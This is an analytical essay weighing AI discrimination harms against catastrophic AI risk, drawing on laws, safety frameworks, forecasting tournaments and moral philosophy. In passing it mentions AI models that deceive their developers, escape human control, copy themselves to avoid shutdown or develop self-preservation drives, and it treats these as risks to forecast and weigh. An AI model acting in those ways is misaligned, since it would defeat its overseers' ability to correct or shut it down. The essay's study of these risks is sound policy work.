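Lowering the threshold from 50 people to one would not bring in the health algorithm, however many patients it harmed, because both laws require a single incident and list only three kinds of conduct. Within these two laws, legislators gave that kind of harm no weight. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On the published facts, a breach like the one in Australia would probably not qualify, although many people who fear an AI takeover would see it as an important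 warning.

The definition doesn't distinguish between a harm just above the threshold and one far above it. This matters little in a disclosure law, since a company has to describe its precautions in both cases.

The weights are also likely to last. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

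### Do other laws cover discrimination?

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than on more immediate problems like bias, misinformation and privacy. The usual defence is that other laws deal with those problems. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, which makes the RAISE Act an exception. On this view, it would be wrong to infer a state's priorities from one law.

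Neither legislature gives this reason in the findings at the start of its law. California's findings say that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, that the state needs early warning from the most advanced developers, and that it should avoid burdening smaller companies. New York's findings are similar, and neither set mentions discrimination.

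The defence is also incomplete, because murder, theft and cyberattacks were already illegal before SB 53. If existing prohibitions were enough, the state would not need this law either. A better argument is that courts can compensate a person who was wrongly refused a loan, and the threat of lawsuits gives lenders a reason to be careful. Nobody could adequately compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and a company that caused one would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage. That gives legislators a reason to require precautions against catastrophes in particular.

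This argument works less well when people can't tell that they have been discriminated against. A patient who doesn't know that an algorithm left them off a referral list has no reason to sue. SB 53's duties, such as publishing assessments and reporting incidents, would help with this problem, so the case for applying them to large-scale discrimination is stronger than the division of labour between laws suggests.

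### Fundamental rights in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more widely. The definition, as quoted by Emergo by UL, includes large-scale damage to people's fundamental rights, alongside threats to health, security and society at large. Protection from discrimination is one of those rights, so biased decisions can in principle be a systemic risk.

The details are in a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Each company draws up its own list of such risks from broad categories,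 according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

Discrimination therefore has some weight under the code, but the company partly decides how much. A developer must assess weapons risks even if it considers them irrelevant, but if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights, it has nothing further to assess on that subject. This difference isn't always clear from public descriptions. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, the European Commission gave "risks to fundamental rights and safety" as its first example of systemic risk.

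According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) included infringements of fundamental rights among the main risks, but the third draft moved them to a second category. The drafters reasoned that the companies that build products on a model should be responsible for such harms. This reasoning has some merit, because the same language model can write poems or screen job applicants, and only the company doing the screening knows who the applicants are. The final safety chapter covers models and not the systems built from them, and the AI Act has separate rules for systems used in areas such as hiring.

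However, the same reasoning could apply to some of the four mandatory risks. A developer doesn't know who will use its model for a cyberattack either. A bias that enters during training also spreads to every product that uses the model, and the developer is best placed to find it.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that measures should be stricter for higher levels of risk "or uncertain risks of severe harm". Under that principle, weak evidence about a possible catastrophe does not justify weaker measures. Someone who thinks governments should act first on harms they can observe would reject the principle, and the draft gives no forecast that could settle the disagreement.

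The code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, and that the Commission planned to start enforcing the rules for these models in August 2026.

### What makes a company act

Large AI companies had written their own safety frameworks before any of these rules applied. In a typical framework, the company promises to add specified safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that the model could, for example, give real help to someone building a biological weapon.

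Silva and Oduro, drawing on published reviews, report that most of these frameworks have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for discrimination. A model could perform much worse for Black users in housing or employment without triggering the promised safeguards. A company may still test for bias under other policies, but its framework doesn't commit it to withhold a model because of the results.

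They name two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists "unlawful discrimination at scale", which leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. Cohere's customers may help explain its choice, since a bank that buys a model probably worries more about an illegal lending decision than about a rogue superintelligence.

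Companies have a practical reason for leaving discrimination out. A trigger works well for an ability that a model either lacks or gains, such as designing a pathogen. Every language model has some bias, so a simple trigger would go off for all of them. NVIDIA's wording shows one way around this, because "unlawful" and "at scale" set a threshold that many biased outputs would not reach. Finding the right threshold would be difficult, but it is also difficult for loss of control.

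The frameworks have also influenced the laws. SB 53 notes that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and it requires large developers to publish one that covers catastrophic risk. California thus mandated coverage of dangers similar to those the companies had chosen themselves, and New York then copied California. Anyone ranking AI safety problems should therefore not count the appearance of the same few risks in company frameworks and state laws as independent endorsements.

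### An institute changes its name

When the UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so that it could concentrate on the most serious risks with security implications.

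With this change, the government kept present harms that involve crime and dropped those that involve unfair treatment. The new remit includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which criminals already commit with the help of AI, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The change therefore did not simply put the future ahead of the present. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary at the time, said that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that it had given bias little attention under its old name.

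### Averaging the two concerns

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, scores AI companies on both present harms and catastrophic risk. In the 2025 editions of its AI Safety Index, expert reviewers graded companies in six areas, including "current harms" and "existential safety". The overall grade is an average across the six areas.

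In a plain average of six grades, each area counts for one-sixth. If an A is worth 4 points and a D is worth 1, improving from a D to an A on either current harms or existential safety raises a company's overall score by half a point. People on both sides of the dispute could object to this equal weighting. It counts preventing extinction as no more important than reducing the harm that chatbots do today, and it lets a company make up for harming its users by planning well for superintelligence.

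The real balance is less even than one-sixth each, because two of the other areas, risk assessment and safety frameworks, deal largely with dangerous capabilities and severe risks. Catastrophic risk therefore influences about half of the overall grade.

An average can also hide a low grade in the area a reader cares about most. No company scored above a D for existential safety in either 2025 edition, yet the best overall grade was a C+. Someone who thinks a company must not do badly in any area could use its lowest grade instead of its average, in which case no company would have scored above a D.

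## Would better forecasts settle the order?

Some of these priorities would change if people knew more. A legislator who became certain that AI could never escape human control would presumably remove that danger from the law, whatever their values. We can use the invented example to calculate how far either a forecast or the values would have to move before the order changes.

The expected deaths over five years were 5,000 from biased decisions, 20,000 from an AI-assisted attack and 8 million from loss of control, which had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone.

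### Moving the forecast, then the values

Suppose everyone counts every death equally and disagrees only about how likely loss of control is. Loss of control ranks first as long as its probability is above 0.00025% (1 in 400,000). Below that, it ranks behind the attack, and below 0.0000625% (1 in 1.6 million), it also ranks behind biased decisions. Two people with the same values can therefore put it at opposite ends of the list.

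If the probabilities stay fixed, ordinary differences in values can swap the lower two problems but can't move loss of control from first place. In the example, each of a million wrongly denied patients counts as one two-hundredth of a death. Biased decisions would rank above the attack if each denial counted as more than one-fiftieth of a death, which is not an extreme weight for losing medical care. To rank above loss of control, each denial would have to count as more than eight deaths.

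That result depends on the 0.1% probability. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, including two forecasts for 2030 from a 2022 tournament.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Rank of loss of control | Weight at which a death from biased decisions reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the example) | 8,000,000 | First | 1,600 |
| 0.02% (median AI expert) | 1,600,000 | First | 320 |
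| 0.0001% (median superforecaster) | 8,000 | Second | 1.6 |
| 0.00005% | 4,000 | Third | Already reversed |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure needs only a mild preference to rank biased decisions above loss of control, such as the view that a death caused by unfair treatment is somewhat worse than other deaths. Someone who accepts the experts' figure would need a preference 200 times as strong.

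The thresholds depend heavily on tractability. In the earlier example, spending 10 million dollars on auditing algorithms prevented the equivalent of 500 deaths. If the same money removed 0.1% of the risk from loss of control, it would do more good than the audits only if that risk were above 0.00625%. The experts' estimate is above this threshold and the superforecasters' is below it, so the two groups would spend the money differently even if they had the same values. If the money removed only 0.01% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 0.0625% and both groups would fund the audits.

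### How far apart the forecasters are

The two real forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. According to an overview that Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

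For extinction caused by AI, the medians were:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The groups' forecasts differed by the largest ratio for the nearest date, which is the one that matters for a five-year budget. Extinction forecasts also leave out catastrophes that some people would survive. The superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. That means at least 80,000 expected deaths, compared with 8,000 from extinction alone, which is enough to rank AI catastrophe above the invented attack. Some of those deaths might come from misuse, but a prioritizer who considers only extinction would leave out most of the expected deaths, even using the superforecasters' estimates.

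The teams spent months trying to persuade one another, but the organisers found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active (quoted in Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*).

Both groups nevertheless gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra 10,000 dollars or 100 new researchers among existential risks. The superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded. That fits their answer to a different question after the tournament, when they put nuclear risk first in dividing 50 billion dollars in a world that had spent nothing so far. The options were all catastrophic risks, so we can't infer how either group would have treated discrimination.

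Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions with known answers and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern over a more recent 18-month period.

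This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, but it gives much weaker support for choosing the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk over the other group's 0.38%. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and participants who did better on them held no consistent view about long-run risk.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the project. The organisers recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They found the worried participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism community. Because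 the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics initially put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%. The worried group went from 25% to 20%, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had moved them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

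The organisers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would sway them more than theory, whereas the worried group cared more about progress in alignment research.

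Part of the disagreement was about dates. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass people at most economically relevant thinking. But when asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. The worried group gave a 40% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including population collapse and widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%.

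The time horizon, which is partly a value choice, therefore affects how much the forecasts matter. The estimates differ by a factor of about 170 for a funder who counts harm only up to 2100, but nearly agree for one who counts the next thousand years. However, money spent now may do little about a danger that arrives in 2450.

Such stubbornness also appears in disputes outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration on other disputes. About 34% of them said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated.

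### Would knowing the arguments help?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers a more hopeful explanation. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, about two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that we can always switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop drives such as self-preservation. The "tool" group knew less about the safety literature. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea in the paperclip example that different goals share intermediate steps.

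Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People may also have read about AI because they were already worried about it. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey.

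Field also tested the explanation by giving each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. None changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few pages may be too little to change anybody's mind, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration didn't change theirs after 80 hours either.

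Some of Field's statements also mix facts with values. For example, 42% of respondents agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". One respondent could agree because they expect AGI in 2100, and another because they expect it in 2040 and don't plan that far ahead. A better forecast could change only the first respondent's answer.

### When a distant danger becomes a near one

Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive now range from next year to the second half of the century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

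Only three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The change came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the forecast rests on an uncertain measurement.

The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave much later dates. Its experts gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s.

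Different definitions can't explain most of this gap. Lifland and colleagues expect their white-collar milestone decades sooner than the panel expects AGI, even though their milestone requires AI that beats top experts and the panel's AGI only has to beat a professional at the 90th percentile. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, so some members may have changed their forecasts since.

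The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) shows how a short timeline affects a ranking. In May and June, experts estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity, assuming first slow and then rapid progress up to 2030.

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, but by more than twelve for 2030. A tenth of humanity is 800 million people, so a 1% chance that at least that many die by 2030 means at least 8 million expected deaths, the same number as for loss of control in the invented example.

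This weakens one of the best arguments for putting present harms first. In 2023 Lazar and colleagues treated runaway AI as less urgent because they thought it was some way off. If Lifland and colleagues are right, even a two-year plan has to deal with it. The argument that present harms are more certain and easier to reduce remains. A short timeline may strengthen the claim that they are easier to reduce, because a research programme that needs ten years is useless against a danger due in two. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for a pause or a much slower pace of development. Among the leaders surveyed at the 2026 summit, views on misaligned AI also differed according to when they expected AGI.

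Agreement on when AGI will arrive would leave much of the dispute unresolved. After the 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters said 1% and the experts 6%. Without that assumption, the same people's estimates for extinction caused by AI had been 0.225% and 2%, so the gap narrowed only from a factor of nine to six.

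### Are the probabilities worth using?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, none of which works here. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but nothing like this has happened before. The second is to use a model, as astronomers do when they work out the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. The third is personal judgment, which they call a guess.

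A good track record wouldn't show that a forecaster's guess about a very small risk is accurate. In a thought experiment, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. With a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone who exaggerates tiny risks a thousandfold could therefore keep an excellent reputation.

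Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine, and that a forecast its own author can't explain doesn't provide one. This argument applies mainly to governments. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so a foundation dividing its own money could agree with them and still use forecasts.

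Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied within weeks with *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy. According to a summary posted on the EA Forum, Hickman also says that they let us track who predicts AI progress accurately and complement tools such as scenario planning. Tracking accuracy helps less than it seems to, because the organisers of the 2022 tournament learned little about whose long-run estimates to trust from accuracy on short-run questions.

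A better reply is that a ranking implies a probability even when none is stated. In the invented example, someone who counts deaths equally and puts loss of control last is acting as if its chance were below 1 in 1.6 million. They can't be confident that the chance is that low if nobody can estimate it reliably.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters give estimates that are too high, because a common scoring method sets an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens. Some of this apparent overestimation is correct averaging. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. Expected harm depends on that average, so reasonable doubt about a low estimate can matter more than the estimate itself.

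They advise choosing policies that help even if the extinction risk is negligible. Isolating AI agents from networks they have no legitimate reason to enter is a good example, since it protects government databases whether or not a takeover is possible. The choice is harder for measures with serious drawbacks, such as a long pause, that make sense only if the risk is above some level. To decide on those, a government has to judge how likely extinction is, even if it never writes down a figure.

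### Can a forecaster leave the values to someone else?

Philosophers of science debated a version of this problem long before anyone forecast extinction from AI. In a 1953 paper, Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

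Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. The same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and the consequences of error differ between them, so no single standard of evidence would suit them all. On this view, a forecaster's job ends with reporting a probability, such as 0.1%.

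Rudner had anticipated this answer. Settling on 0.1% means accepting another hypothesis, that 0.1% is the right figure, and somebody has to judge when the evidence for it is good enough.

Heather Douglas took the point further from 2000 onwards, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting every borderline slide as a tumour makes the chemical look more dangerous and risks needless regulation, while counting none of them risks letting people be poisoned. Scientists make these choices before anyone calculates a probability, so the person who receives the final figure can't undo them. Douglas also argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but can't replace it. A funder who wants discrimination to come first isn't entitled to lower the estimated probability of extinction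 for that reason.

AI forecasts involve similar choices. An analyst who counts past incidents to predict future ones has to decide whether the Medicare breach was a loss of control or an ordinary security failure, and that decision changes the forecast. Saeri and colleagues had to define "catastrophic" before their panel could estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

Jeffrey's reply still works fairly well for forecasters, who can publish their definitions and borderline decisions along with the probability. It doesn't work for someone ranking problems. If they give three probabilities but don't say how much a denied referral matters compared with a death, they haven't yet produced a ranking. Once they put the three problems in order, they have implicitly answered that question.

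### Where the facts do settle it

Some rankings hold under every plausible weighting of the harms. Suppose one programme would prevent 300 deaths from biased decisions and 200 from attacks, and another, at the same cost, would prevent 200 and 100. The first is better however we weigh the two kinds of death, provided neither has a negative weight, so the choice isn't a matter of values. Such cases are common when a funder compares two ways of auditing algorithms. They are less common when the funder compares audits with research on controlling AI agents, because the audits and the research each prevent harm that the other doesn't.

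Facts can also settle an order when the gap between two problems is so large that ordinary differences in values wouldn't change the ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, though it might kill everyone. People with very different values agree on this because they all think the chance is tiny. Similarly, if everyone accepted a 0.1% chance of loss of control, and agreed that money could reduce that risk about as well as it reduces bias, hardly anyone would put biased decisions first.

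Biased decisions and the attack are much closer together. If people count each denial as anywhere from 1/200 to 1/20 of a death, a better forecast would settle the order only if it put the chance of the attack below 0.5% or above 5%.

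## Which value judgments change the order?

How much a denied referral counts compared with a death is a value judgment, and it can reverse the order of biased decisions and the attack. Value judgments about who counts, how harms to different people add up, and what people owe to those they have wronged can change the ranking much more. We can test each one on the invented example, which began with 5,000 expected deaths from biased decisions, 20,000 from an AI-assisted attack, and 8 million from a 0.1% chance that loss of control kills everyone.

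### Do people who are not yet born count?

The 8 million includes only people alive today. Longtermists, who think effects on the long-run future should be a main concern, or the main one, would add everyone who would otherwise have lived later. Many of them start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing.

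Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for 10,000 trillion lives of normal length. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. According to Thornley's *Summary* of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) take a similar position, that nothing about what we do now matters more than how it affects the far future.

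With Bostrom's figure, the 0.1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 trillion lives, and loss of control outweighs biased decisions by 2 billion to one instead of 1,600 to one. The probability above which loss of control ranks first drops from 1 in 400,000 if only living people count to 1 in 500 billion if future people count too. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would then agree on the order, although their forecasts for 2030 differed by a factor of 200.

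Many people who reject this reasoning hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. Someone who never exists loses nothing, so extinction is bad only for the people whose lives it cuts short. In an older passage quoted in *person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), Bostrom put this loss at about 40 years for each person then alive. At 40 years per person, the expected loss in the invented example is 320 million years of life from loss of control and 200,000 from biased decisions. The ratio is again 1,600 to one, so rejecting longtermism doesn't put present harms first, though it does make the order depend on the forecast again.

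Person-affecting views have trouble with choices that affect who is born. Suppose a reckless policy makes life in 2200 much worse but also changes who meets whom, so that entirely different people are alive by then. None of them can complain that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that every version of the view gives implausible answers in such cases. Defenders can reply that counting all possible people has implausible results too, since it could justify enormous sacrifices today for a minuscule reduction in extinction risk.

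David Thorstad criticises the longtermists' arithmetic without disputing whose interests count. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries, but at 20% it is worth only four. Someone who thinks extinction is very likely in every century must also think that humanity probably has a short future, so there is less value in preventing extinction in any one century.

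In this model the two effects cancel exactly. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, so removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which is *f* × *v*. If we use five-year periods and assume that loss of control is the only threat of extinction, removing the whole risk for one period is worth five more years of humanity. That is about 40 billion years of life, whether the risk was 0.1% or one in a million. This gain is far below Bostrom's figure but still 200,000 times the loss from biased decisions. Thorstad's model therefore undermines the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but loss of control still ranks first.

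Longtermists can answer that the risk won't stay constant. If humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will be very safe afterwards, surviving the next few centuries secures an enormous future. Thorstad thinks this hypothesis has little support. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that his criticism works only if the chance of a long, safe future is essentially zero. Even a 1% chance of reaching Bostrom's 10,000 trillion lives is worth 100 trillion lives in expectation. The arithmetic is correct, but the case for longtermism then rests on a probability that nobody can measure.

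### What cost-benefit analysis says without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter written for *Essays on longtermism* (2025), that governments can justify spending on catastrophes without settling any of this. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they calculate that Americans alive today have on average about a 1% chance of dying within a decade in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

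Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of precautions, including vaccine research, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a life by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share of the benefit alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost.

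The weak point is the estimate of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of our world and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think it would, and consider 0.5 percentage points a better estimate, but a reader who disagrees has no data to check. AI also accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so we can learn little from the total about whether the AI part is good value.

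A project can also pass a cost-benefit test without being the top priority. On the cautious figures, the package returns about $1.60 per dollar. In the invented example, $10 million spent on audits prevents harm equal to 500 deaths. At $7 million per death, that is a return of $350 per dollar. Real audits may return much less, but a government could accept everything Shulman and Thornley say about catastrophes and still find that repairing algorithms is the better use of its next dollar.

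### Can many small claims outweigh a few large ones?

All these calculations add up harms to different people. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives a case in which adding seems wrong. An unconscious man is lying on a railway track, and a bystander can save him by stopping the train, which would make every passenger late. It seems wrong to let the man die however many passengers there are, because each would only be late and nobody would experience their combined inconvenience.

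Some philosophers compare people's complaints, meaning how much each person stands to lose. Under a non-aggregative view, the person with the strongest complaint comes first, however many people have weaker ones. Under a partially aggregative view, complaints can be added together if they are similar enough in strength to the strongest one. Ten people facing paralysis can then outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing headaches can.

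The table applies this to the invented example, measuring each person's stake as a share of a death. It assumes that 40 million patients share the risk of biased decisions, that a million of them will be wrongly denied care over five years, and that each denial counts as one two-hundredth of a death. The last column uses the earlier assumption that $10 million removes 10% of the harm from biased decisions. It also assumes that the same amount spent on extinction risk would lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 16 million.

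| Person | Stake if the whole problem disappears | Stake in spending $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patient who is certain to be denied care | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Patient who doesn't know whether this will happen | 0.0125% | 0.00125% |
| Anyone facing loss of control | 0.1% | 0.00000625% |

If money could remove either problem entirely, a non-aggregative ranking would depend on whether anyone could identify the victims of biased decisions in advance. A patient who is certain to be denied care has a stronger complaint than someone with a 0.1% chance of dying, but a patient who only might be denied care has a weaker one. A partial aggregationist would probably treat 0.1% and 0.5% as similar enough to add across people, so 8 billion people would easily outweigh a million.

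The $10 million grant gives a clearer result. Both uses of the money prevent the equivalent of 500 deaths, so someone who adds up harms would be indifferent. But even a patient who doesn't know what will happen has 200 times as much at stake as a person facing loss of control, so a non-aggregative ranking puts the audits first. A partially aggregative ranking probably does too.

Curran reaches a similar conclusion with the example of a philanthropist who has two options. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die, or he can fund AI security research that lowers a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation. Curran argues that anyone sceptical of aggregation must choose the patients.

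One objection is that if the catastrophe happens, each victim will lose a whole life, not a two-millionth of one. Curran replies that the citizens share a single risk. If they faced separate risks, as drivers do, Arthur could expect the research to save about 50 people and could tell the patients so. With a shared risk, either all 100 million die or, almost certainly, nobody does, so Arthur would be letting ten people die while expecting the research to save no one.

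Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, finds the same conflict in the argument by Greaves and MacAskill. They want to show not only that putting the far future first has the best results, but that we *ought* to do it, and for the second claim they rely on the idea that ordinary duties give way when enough is at stake. Heikkinen accepts that the duty not to lie gives way when a lie would save ten lives. But if letting one person die would prevent every broken nail in history, the total at stake might be huge and still consist of trivial complaints. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists would do better to argue against anti-aggregative views than to accommodate them, because most longtermist projects offer people either small benefits or tiny chances of large ones.

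Comparing complaints has a serious drawback for anyone who manages a budget. If each $10 million grant lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 16 million, then 16,000 grants would remove the whole 0.1%. A government that considered the grants one at a time might reject them all because each person's stake is so small, but it might accept a single programme made up of the same grants. A good rule for setting priorities shouldn't depend on how the spending is divided into grants.

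Curran admits that the argument would also count against much of what governments do to reduce the risk of natural disasters. Curran thinks a plausible moral theory should require saving the man on the track and at least permit work on catastrophic risks, but there may be no consistent theory that does both.

### Do the worst-off and the victims of injustice come first?

Critics of AI safety often say it neglects people who are already disadvantaged. They may mean that harm matters more when it falls on someone badly off, that we have a special duty to address injustice, or that the wrong people are deciding what counts as a catastrophe. These three arguments affect the ranking differently.

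Giving priority to the badly off can move biased decisions above the attack, but not above loss of control. Suppose a death counts ten times as much if the victim belongs to the worst-off tenth of humanity, and that biased decisions harm only people in that group. The figure for biased decisions then rises from 5,000 to 50,000. But the attack and loss of control would kill badly off people too. If a tenth of their victims belong to the same group, the attack rises to 38,000 and loss of control to 15.2 million. However large the extra weight, the figure for loss of control remains more than 160 times the figure for biased decisions, because loss of control threatens so many of the same people.

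That calculation supports the standard reply that extinction would also kill the disadvantaged. Silva and Oduro report that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave a version of this reply when an interviewer asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He said the other issues would no longer matter once everyone was extinct. But the reply depends on the probability of extinction. If it is one in a million, the same tenfold priority gives loss of control 15,200 and biased decisions 50,000, so present harms come first.

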